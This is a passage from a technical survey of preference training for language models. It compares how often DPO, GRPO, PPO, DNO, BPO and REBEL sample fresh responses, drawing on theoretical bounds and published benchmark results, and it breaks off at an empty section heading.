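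Each round must also find the exact minimum of its loss. This is easy for the linear policies in the theorem because the DPO loss is convex in $\theta$. In practice, DNO and OAPL stop well short of the minimum, so the new policy may still have better coverage than the old one, but not by the amount in the formula.

The value of further rounds also depends on noise in the verdicts. Kim and colleagues point out that if the learner receives exact reward scores and the linear model is correct, one large enough batch determines $\theta^*$ and further rounds are unnecessary. For more general models trained on scores, they prove that using multiple rounds makes the error fall in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, until it reaches the reward model's own error.

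These bounds separate offline training from training in rounds, but they provide no evidence that rounds beat updates at every step. The lower bound covers learners confined to the starting policy's responses, and online learners are not confined to those. The upper bound does not apply to online training either. A batch of 64 pairs may be far below the threshold, but online training does not refit the policy from scratch to each batch. It takes a small step from the current weights, which can accumulate information from many batches.

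Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is more useful for that comparison because it holds for every algorithm, however often it collects data. For small $\varepsilon$, some problems require on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons times the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions. Two rounds achieve the same dependence on $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$. In this setting, continual updates could reduce the constants or the size of the first batch, but could not make the number of comparisons needed grow more slowly as the accuracy increases.

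### Earlier theory on limiting policy changes

Other areas of reinforcement learning had already produced results on how rarely a learner can change its policy. Matsushima and colleagues, who coined "deployment efficiency", found that ordinary algorithms do not automatically adapt to having few deployments. They tested several methods on simulated robots, allowing 5 to 10 deployments with 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data from each. Offline algorithms, rerun on each new batch, often made hardly any progress.

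The paper's own method trained several models of the robot's movement on each batch, then improved the policy inside those models. After every deployment, it restarted from a policy trained to imitate the one that had collected the latest data, and it limited the KL divergence of each update. Periodic RLHF is similar in outline, but between rounds of data collection it trains the policy against a learned reward model instead of in a learned simulator.

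Huang and colleagues (2022) studied the minimum number of deployments needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They fixed the number of attempts per deployment in advance and let it grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without this limit, a single deployment could be large enough to try everything.

The number of deployments needed depends on the horizon $H$, the number of decisions in each attempt. Suppose a corridor has 100 doors, each with ten keys, and a wrong key ends the attempt. If a deployment makes 10,000 attempts with random keys, about one gets through four doors. The next deployment can repeat those four choices and explore four more, so the whole corridor takes about 25 deployments. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of deployments must grow in proportion to $H$, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the policies can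 choose at random. Policies that always act the same way in the same situation need on the order of $dH$ deployments, where $d$ is the feature dimension, because each deployment explores only about one new direction.

They also give algorithms that nearly match these bounds. For deterministic policies, using more deployments reduces the data needed from each. With about $2dH$ deployments, the required batch size grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. With $6dH$, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2.4}$ and also grows more slowly with $d$ and $H$.

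A related line of work measures regret, the total reward lost during learning by not using the best policy from the start. Regret is hardly worse when the learner seldom changes its policy. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) builds on an older method for bandits, which are problems with a single decision per attempt. The method works in stages. Each stage tries the remaining options and drops those that are clearly worse, and the next stage is longer so that it can tell apart the ones that are left. Out of $K$ attempts, stage $k$ takes about $K^{1-1/2^k}$. A million attempts divide into stages of about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000, and a fifth stage takes the remainder.

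With these lengths, every stage loses about $\sqrt{K}$ units of reward. After a stage of length $T$, the surviving options are within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best, so the second stage loses about $32{,}000/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 1,000 units, and the third loses about $178{,}000/\sqrt{32{,}000}$, also 1,000. In the worst case, even a learner that can adapt after every attempt has regret of at least this order. The number of stages grows as $\log\log K$, which is practically a constant. Qiao and colleagues note that the double logarithm of the number of atoms in the observable universe is only about 5.

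The number of rounds needed also grows with the horizon $H$. For problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Qiao and colleagues achieve near-optimal growth in regret with about $HSA \log\log T$ policy changes, where $T$ is the total number of steps, and prove that their kind of algorithm needs at least that many. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, fix the whole schedule before learning starts and need only about $H + \log\log K$ batches, because each batch runs a mixture of policies that explores many states at once. Bandit problems need only $\log\log K$ batches, and the extra $H$ is needed to learn where sequences of actions lead.

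*A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Gu, 2023) presents an algorithm that changes policy only when the data gathered since the last change have reduced the uncertainty enough, rather than on a fixed schedule. The algorithm needs about $dH$ changes to achieve near-optimal regret, where $d$ now measures how complex the value functions are. The analogous rule for preference training would start a new round when the latest comparisons had reduced the reward model's uncertainty enough, which requires a reliable measure of that uncertainty.

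### A whole response as one action

Kim and colleagues and Zhao, Ye and colleagues both treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. This gives a horizon of $H = 1$, whereas counting each token as a decision would give a 1,000-token response a horizon of 1,000. Plain text generation allows this treatment because each token leads to a known next state, and only the oracle's evaluation of the finished response is unknown. With $H = 1$, the lower bounds that grow with the horizon no longer rule out a handful of rounds.

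A bandit algorithm that tries every option is useless when the options are all possible texts. The preference theories avoid this by assuming that rewards generalise across responses, and the remaining difficulty appears in the coverage coefficient. Suppose a proof needs ten correct steps and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time, so that it writes a complete proof once in ten billion attempts. Two rounds might be enough in theory, but only if the first were enormous. If the oracle can recognise partial progress, 10,000 attempts should produce about one that gets the first four steps right. A policy that learned those steps could learn four more in the next round and finish in the third, much as in the corridor. More rounds can therefore help far more than larger rounds when a good response requires many unlikely steps.

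The horizon also becomes important again when a model calls tools, browses websites or talks with a user over several turns, because early mistakes can then keep it from reaching whole parts of the task. For such training, the lower bounds of Huang and colleagues are a better guide to the difficulty than the two-round theorems.

The results on regret apply less directly to preference training. Regret counts every poor answer given during training, which makes sense when each answer goes to a patient or a customer. Most preference training discards the answers sampled along the way, and only the final policy matters. The algorithms behind these results also explore deliberately. The algorithm from Qiao and colleagues starts with a list of every deterministic policy and removes the bad ones, which is impossible for a language model. DPO in rounds samples only from its current policy, so if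 the first batch misses the useful responses, nothing in the method directs later sampling toward them.

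## Controlled experiments: changing how often new responses are sampled

The theory gives reasons to prefer a few rounds of sampling to a fixed dataset, but it does not settle whether sampling at every update would be even better. An experiment can test this by keeping the loss the same and changing only the synchronisation interval, which is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta came closest to this design.

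### From every update to every hundred

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model already able to follow instructions. They trained it with DPO at several intervals and with GRPO at every update. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. The offline and online data therefore came from the same kind of model but differed in how old its weights were.

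One set of runs used mathematics problems with known answers, and a program checked the model's final answers. To make a DPO pair, the team randomly picked one correct and one incorrect response, skipping problems the model always or never solved. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
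| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Sampling new responses every 100 updates did as well as sampling them at every update. Staleness can't explain why an interval of 10 scored below an interval of 100 on two of the benchmarks, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The paper gives standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500, calculated from 50 sampled answers to each problem. These include variation from sampling a trained model's answers, but not variation between training runs.

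The other runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst for each prompt. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with win rates adjusted for length, and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts. Two column headings in the paper's table appear to be swapped, so the order below follows another of its tables, which repeats several of the scores.

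| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
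| GRPO, refreshed every update | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses mattered much more here than in mathematics. In the first column, moving from offline to every-update DPO added 30 points, and an interval of 10 achieved 95% of that gain. In the last column, however, the interval of 10 fell seven points behind every-update DPO, well outside the reported error, although the other judge rated the two models about equal on the same benchmark. GRPO trailed every-update DPO in three columns and led in the fourth.

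These "semi-online" runs still refreshed the generating model often. The instruction runs lasted 1,500 updates, so refreshing every 10 updates meant 150 refreshes. In the mathematics runs, an interval of 100 updates covered 6,400 problems, fewer than many developers would use in one round. The results show that sampling at every update is unnecessary for DPO in this setting, but they don't show that a handful of large rounds would work as well.

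A longer interval lets many machines generate responses in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues point out this advantage but do not measure the time saved. A longer interval also means copying weights to the generating model less often, which is one reason *CoRe* (2026), which describes a query rewriter for video search, uses a similar schedule. Its reported experience is consistent with semi-online training closing most of the gap to fully online training.

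The study used only one starting model. In the instruction runs, the team also kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on 470 held-out prompts. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but it hides some of the harm from instability, because a run is judged by its best checkpoint even if the model later gets much worse.

High scores on some benchmarks came with losses on others. Every-update DPO on instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on instruction and math prompts together avoided this loss, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. The team tested this mixture only with every-update DPO, so the results don't show whether a longer interval would reduce or worsen forgetting.

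### Instability in the same runs

An interval of 100 updates worked in mathematics but was too unstable on instructions, partly because the instruction runs had far fewer prompts. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, they went through every prompt in about 31 updates, so an interval of 100 would have meant about three passes with responses from the same old policy. The mathematics runs had more than 250,000 problems and could go 100 updates without repeating one. They also used a $\beta$ ten times larger, which keeps the policy closer to its reference.

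Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, and traced some of these divergences to Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a tiny gradient can produce nearly as large a step as a big one. When the loss is almost flat, the steps mostly follow noise. Adam limits this effect by adding a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator. If a weight's gradient is typically one millionth, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ leaves the step almost unchanged, while the $10^{-4}$ the team used for mathematics shrinks it about a hundredfold. Raising epsilon made divergence rarer but slowed learning, and the team could offset the slowdown with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping.

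In mathematics, responses also became much shorter when the team kept the reference policy fixed, and the reward on validation problems fell. The starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so training on pairs of correct and incorrect responses encouraged brevity as well as correctness. In the failed runs, the effect on length outweighed the effect on correctness. In the instruction runs, the policy learned to write longer answers because the reward model scored them higher.

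Both losses also made the policy's next-token choices much more predictable in mathematics. The team measured this with entropy, which is high when many tokens are likely and low when one dominates. Entropy fell in every run except the offline one. In that run, the unchanged starting model wrote the responses, so the measurement could not detect a fall. The team added an entropy reward to the DPO loss at four strengths but still found it hard to keep entropy stable.

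So a regression loss alone did not make training stable. Most of the failures Lanchantin and colleagues describe occurred with DPO, although they also found GRPO less stable when they divided its loss by response length.

### Fewer, longer rounds

Rosset and colleagues, who first tested the idea in 2024, used much longer rounds. They split the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into three parts and used one part in each round of DNO. Each round produced between 50,000 and 103,000 new pairs. At 64 pairs per update and one pass over the data, that is roughly 800 to 1,600 updates between refreshes, not counting updates on the older pairs mixed in.

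The starting model was Orca-2.5, which has 7 billion parameters. GPT-4-Turbo was the teacher and judge during training. It also judged AlpacaEval 2.0 and supplied the answers that models were compared against, which gave an advantage to any model that had learned its preferences. The other benchmark, MT-Bench, scores answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
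|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.99 | 10.76 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO, four epochs | 18.22 | 19.49 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 16.13 | 16.18 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO "lookahead", one epoch | 18.28 | 18.58 | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO, three rounds | 24.97 | 22.59 | 2,228 | 7.48 |

DNO's lead over offline DPO was nearly seven points on the raw win rate but only three after length control, since its responses were 18% longer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of when responses were sampled. Offline DPO learned from other models' responses in UltraFeedback, while DNO learned mainly from its own responses and its teacher's. DNO also received far more feedback than the offline dataset contained, because GPT-4-Turbo scored six responses to nearly every prompt.

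In the more informative "lookahead" run, Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them, and trained the starting model on them for one epoch. The responses and verdicts were the same as in DNO, but the win rate dropped to that of offline DPO. The later pairs may have been useful only to a policy that had already learned from the earlier ones. Or DNO may have moved further from the starting model because it reset its reference policy each round, which lets the effect of the reward accumulate. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The pooled run had the best MT-Bench score of all, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its score is weaker evidence.

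SPIN shows that new responses alone are not enough. It samples from the latest policy in every round but always treats the teacher's response as the winner, without having the responses judged. In this test it performed worse than offline DPO. By the third round of DNO, the judge preferred the student's response to the teacher's in 64% of the new training pairs, and SPIN would have labelled such pairs backwards.

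A larger run used about 600,000 prompts in six rounds of 100,000. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.96 after the first round (below the starting model's 10.76) to 33.05 after the sixth. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the size of each. A comparison they do not make supports this. After three rounds, the larger run had used five times as many prompts as the original DNO run, yet its length-controlled score was slightly lower (21.81 against 22.59), and it surpassed that run only in later rounds. But the two runs used different mixtures of prompts, and no offline run used the larger dataset, so the final score does not show how much the rounds contributed.

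Long rounds can also preserve mistakes. In the original run, average response length jumped from 162 words to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. Rosset and colleagues consider the jump computation wasted on a false signal. They warn that an error in judging carries over into every later round and can be fixed only by going back to the round that introduced it.

Rosset and colleagues present DNO as a remedy for online methods that waste samples or become unstable, but they did not test this claim with a policy-gradient run. Their results do favour sampling new responses in rounds over training on a fixed dataset. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result, with iterative DPO consistently beating offline DPO.

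Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on about 10,000 comparisons per task. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied only how many phases they collected them in. With two phases, the starting model generated the first half of the responses and the half-trained model generated the rest. BPO uses the DPO loss but resets the reference policy to the model that generated the current responses. The figures below are win rates against human-written text, averaged over three training runs.

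| Training | Summarisation (TL;DR) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| BPO, two phases | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| DPO at every update, fixed reference | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| BPO at every update | 89.5 | 93.5 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that two-phase BPO roughly matched DPO with collection at every update, but that comparison changes the reference policy as well as the timing. Two-phase BPO achieved 47% of the gain that every-update BPO made over offline training in summarisation, and 61% in helpfulness. One refresh therefore helped a lot for so little extra collection, but refreshing more often helped further.

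The win rates need some caution because the reward model that labelled the training pairs also determined the wins in the final test. If the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, its score would have risen, and sampling new responses at every update gave it the most opportunities to do so.

### What a refreshed reference contributes

In *BPO*, refreshing the reference mattered more than refreshing the data in summarisation, but less in helpfulness. In summarisation, sampling new responses at every update with a fixed reference added 5 points to offline DPO, and refreshing the reference added another 12. In helpfulness, the gains were 8 and 3. Xu and colleagues checked whether the refreshed reference helped merely because it was a better model. They gave online DPO a fixed reference that BPO had already trained to a high win rate, and online DPO still did clearly worse than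 BPO.

The mathematics results of Lanchantin and colleagues have the same complication. They updated the reference model along with the generating model, so moving from offline to semi-online DPO changed both. They kept the reference model fixed in the instruction runs, so those runs give cleaner evidence for the effect of fresh responses.

Refreshing the reference at every update keeps DPO in the position where each DNO round begins, with the policy equal to its reference. Every pair then gets a weight of one half, and the gradient is

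$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big)$$

In the version of GRPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. With one correct and one incorrect response in a group, the advantages are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Leaving aside GRPO's KL penalty, the gradient is the same expression without the factor $\beta$, and Adam largely cancels such constant factors. The two methods' similar scores in mathematics are therefore unsurprising. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried using every correct-incorrect pair in a group, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, but neither made a substantial difference.

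With a refresh at every update, nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards its starting point. This may explain some of the instability that Xu and colleagues saw. They trained BPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With a single set, performance deteriorated within the first 40 updates. Using a slow-moving average of the policy as the reference did not help, and training was stable only when they optimised five sets and merged them.

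If a refreshed reference accounts for much of the gain, refreshing it should also help when the data never change. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, tested this by changing existing losses in two ways. At regular intervals, they copy the policy's weights into the reference just before an update, so the reference stays one step behind. They also clip the log-ratio between policy and reference for each token to between −1.5 and 1.5 before it enters the loss. They derive both changes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities, but their experiments test only whether the changes help, not whether prospect theory explains why.

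They applied the modifications to DPO, GRPO and KTO (a loss computed on single responses marked good or bad), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with raw win rates in brackets.

| Loss | Fixed data | Fixed data, humanline version | New data every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.07 (16.07) | 24.82 (20.18) | 24.96 (22.99) |
| KTO | 17.40 (14.13) | 22.19 (14.70) | 22.45 (19.47) |
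| GRPO | 15.52 (12.61) | 25.24 (18.11) | 25.05 (18.82) |

Models trained on fixed data with the modified losses match those trained on new data in length-controlled win rate. Most of the improvement comes from refreshing the reference model, but closing the gap completely also requires clipping. The raw win rates are less favourable. The humanline version of KTO hardly improves on ordinary offline training in raw win rate, because the resulting model produces much shorter answers, which length control compensates for.

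The "online" runs in this study used short rounds, with new responses sampled once every 32 updates, because sampling at every update was slower and gave worse results. The study therefore shows that fixed data can match batched on-policy training. The worse results from sampling at every update are also consistent with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the shortest interval is not always the best.

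How well training on fixed data works also depends on which data are used. When Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B with the humanline version of DPO, it reached 67.5% after length control using responses from a smaller Gemma model, about the same as the online run's 66.5%. With responses from Llama-3-8B, it reached only 56.3%. The best warning sign they found was a low average log-probability of the data's tokens under the starting policy. In a separate test, training on the quarter of the responses with the lowest values worked clearly worse than training on the rest. In terms of the coverage theory, old data can replace new data if they resemble what the policy might write.

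### Stale samples in GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at an interval of 1 because they did not want to depend on a method without a proof. The usual justification for PPO's token-by-token correction relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives a whole response one advantage. As a result, their study shows that DPO tolerates stale samples but does not show whether GRPO tolerates them less.

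*GAC* (2026) fills part of this gap by training models on reasoning tasks with GRPO while the samples lag behind the policy by a set amount. Rewards deteriorated as the lag grew from 8 to 16, and training collapsed at 32. At a lag of 16, two existing corrections for old data left Qwen3-8B four to five points below synchronised GRPO across seven benchmarks. The paper's method, which controls how the gradients align, scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronised training, and stayed stable even at a lag of 32.

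Training on responses that old does not always collapse. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with GRPO and sampled 64 batches at a time, once every 64 updates, so the average response was about 32 updates old. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse this way than when it sampled at every update, but it kept learning. The humanline version caught up with every-update GRPO within 1,000 updates, and after 1,600 updates both solved 59.3% of the test problems.

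In standard GRPO, the ratio compares the current policy with the one that generated the response, which partly corrects for the sample's age. The humanline version compares the current policy with a recently refreshed reference, which is a slightly earlier version of the same policy, so the ratio limits the size of recent changes and no longer corrects for age. The refresh rate has to suit the task. Refreshing the reference at every update worked best for instruction following but made the reward collapse in mathematics, where intervals of 12 to 24 updates were stable.

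These results suggest that unmodified GRPO needs fresher samples than DPO, which tolerated an interval of 100 in mathematics. But they come from different models, datasets and learning rates, and none of the studies ran both losses over the same range of intervals. Developers who use policy gradients tend to keep the lag short. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, limits the number of responses being generated at once to twice the batch size, so that a typical response spans at most about two versions of the policy.

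### Whose responses to learn from, and when

All these experiments test how old the policy's own responses can be. A weak policy may do better to start with responses from other models. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO for two rounds and tried every combination of static and on-policy data. The static data were responses from various models in UltraFeedback, and the on-policy data came from the model being trained. The preference model PairRM labelled both. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

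| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static only | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy only | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from static ones. Zephyr, which had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, gained less than half as much from its own responses as from static ones. After a round on static data, though, Zephyr's own responses worked much better than static ones. It reached 33.3% with a round on static responses followed by a round on its own, compared with 19.2% for two rounds on its own. Phi-2 did slightly better with static data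 throughout, but its scores changed so little that they are weak evidence either way.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A policy that rarely writes good answers first needs varied examples that show which answers the judge prefers. Once it can write good answers itself, the quality of the responses matters more than their variety. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. At the start, the Llama-3 responses improved Zephyr by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the static data. After a round on static data, they improved it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the static data.

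The pattern also fits the theory of coverage, since data from other sources can improve a weak policy until its own samples become informative. DNO gets a similar benefit from mixing its teacher's responses with the student's from the first round. Lanchantin and colleagues' study used only one starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It resembles the Llama-3 model here, so it should be the kind that benefits most from its own responses.

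Sun and colleagues also propose a test that takes little compute for deciding when to switch from static to on-policy data. For each prompt, the judge compares two of the policy's responses with two static ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the next round should use them. At the start, the policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After one static round, Zephyr's responses won 66%. The test picked the better source for eight of the nine starting points in the table. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the policy's responses won 58% of comparisons but static data brought the larger gain.

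A second, more serious failure occurred with SLiC-HF, a different pairwise loss. The test indicated that Llama-3 should use on-policy data after a static round, but training on those data cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The same sequence with DPO had raised the win rate to 40.6%. Sun and colleagues attributed the drop to the difference between the losses but did not establish its cause.

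## Controlled experiments: policy gradients against regression losses

DPO and SLiC-HF are both regression losses, and the contrast between them shows that the choice of loss can matter a great deal even when the schedule stays the same. Comparisons between regression losses and policy gradients are harder to interpret, because most of them train the policy gradient on fresh responses and the regression loss on old ones.

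### A response that is missing from the data

In early 2024, leading chatbots such as ChatGPT relied on PPO, while DPO often did best on academic benchmarks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) tried to explain this discrepancy. It starts with a prompt that has three possible responses. The reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each and never produces response 3. The dataset contains one comparison, in which response 1 beats response 2.

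Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained policy's probabilities for responses 1 and 2. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unintended result | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. Response 3 doesn't appear in the formula, so a policy can give it 90% of the probability and still minimise the loss. PPO cannot reach such a policy, because its KL-penalised optimum multiplies each reference probability by some factor and response 3's reference probability is zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot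 reach some of the policies that minimise it.

The example depends heavily on that zero probability, but a real language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference policy gives response 3 a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly, and the reward model was not trained on response 3 either. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the reward model scores response 3 just 0.61 higher than response 1, the PPO optimum makes response 3 nine times as likely as response 1. The KL penalty therefore protects PPO against small errors in the reward model but not large ones.

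The DPO loss does not push the policy towards response 3 either. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent would raise response 1's logit and lower response 2's by the same amount, making response 3 slightly less likely. The danger comes from shared weights, because in a neural network an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. For one response absent from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some absent responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

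Fresh sampling corrects the mistake in this example if the oracle judges response 3 correctly. If a round ends with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, 18% of the next round's pairs will contain both response 1 and response 3, and verdicts against response 3 will lower its probability. Any response the policy never generates remains unconstrained, but it does no harm until the policy starts generating it. Training in rounds can correct the mistake only after the round in which it occurs, while online training can respond sooner. Neither method corrects it if the verdicts come from a reward model that overrates response 3.

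### PPO against iterative DPO

Xu and colleagues also ran DPO in rounds, which shows how much fresh responses help. They used Llama 2 7B for SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, and HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Code Llama 34B for competitive programming on CodeContests. Separate models scored safety, helpfulness and dialogue quality, while test cases checked the programs.

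| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness | Dialogue reward | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52.1% | −2.12 | 0.532 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.611 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 0.678 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 0.718 | 22.4% |

Training on fresh responses eliminated DPO's disadvantage in safety and about 63% of it in dialogue. In direct comparisons of dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to iterative DPO's 36% to 28%, with the rest ties. Fresh responses did not improve helpfulness, and in programming even iterative DPO made the model much worse than it had been before.

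Test cases give nearly perfect feedback, so noisy labels can't explain the programming result, but the choice of pairs may. On APPS, another programming benchmark, the model wrote five programs per problem for iterative DPO, and if none was correct, a solution from the dataset became the winner. Some winners were therefore programs that the policy might never write. In mathematics, where answers can also be checked, Lanchantin and colleagues found DPO about as good as GRPO when it trained on the model's own correct and incorrect answers.

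PPO also needed careful tuning. With batches of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the starting model and 34.2% for iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy to 44.4%. Testing only the first configuration would have made DPO look better than PPO. On dialogue, the same three changes raised PPO's reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

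Later in the same year, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) separated the effects of the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. With the same preference data, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, but the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO used less compute and trained faster. The 0.7-point difference can't be attributed to PPO's loss, because PPO sampled from the current policy while DPO trained on a fixed set of responses.

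*DDO-RM* (2026) points out that a method with an explicit reward model, unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, can score new responses. The two methods therefore have different information even if they start from the same labels. A fair test would use the same reward model, prompts and generation budget for both.

### REBEL

Gao and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. REBEL, PPO and a version of DPO all sampled new summaries from the current policy at every iteration, and the reward model was the same size as the policy. The figures are win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three training runs.

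| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| DPO on fresh summaries | 47.2 | 63.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 |

REBEL's lead over PPO was about three points, with a standard deviation between runs of about 1.3 points for each method. The KL divergence from the starting model was not exactly matched, and was slightly higher for REBEL. At 6.9 billion parameters the lead almost disappeared. REBEL scored 78.1, PPO 77.6, and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, 77.9. Gao and colleagues took those PPO and RLOO figures from other papers, so the set-ups may differ.

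The difference between the two regression losses, DPO and REBEL, was larger, at seven to eight points. DPO used only which summary scored higher, while REBEL also used the size of the difference in scores. This suggests that the information in the label matters at least as much as the choice between a policy gradient and a regression loss, though the two regression losses also differ in shape.

REBEL also used fewer resources than the policy gradient methods that performed about as well. It needed two summaries per prompt, compared with four for that version of RLOO, and unlike PPO it didn't train a value model. In a separate image generation test with equal numbers of samples and updates, REBEL improved faster at first than a PPO-style loss, but the two finished at about the same level.

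The summarisation and image experiments collected data in small batches. To test large rounds, Gao and colleagues generated five responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of each five. After one round, REBEL had a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.9% for DPO trained on the same responses. Without length control, the two were nearly equal. A second round raised REBEL's length-controlled win rate to 50.0%, but its ArenaHard score fell from 34.5 to 30.4, and a third round improved neither. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every round reused the same prompts. They did not run PPO in this setting.

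REBEL's loss is also awkward to implement in common training software. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), both responses to a prompt have to stay in the same micro-batch (the part of a batch processed at one time), which interferes with optimisations designed for REINFORCE. The paper avoids this by taking a single gradient step on the squared loss, which amounts to REINFORCE with a group baseline.

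### Tests with the same reward model and prompts

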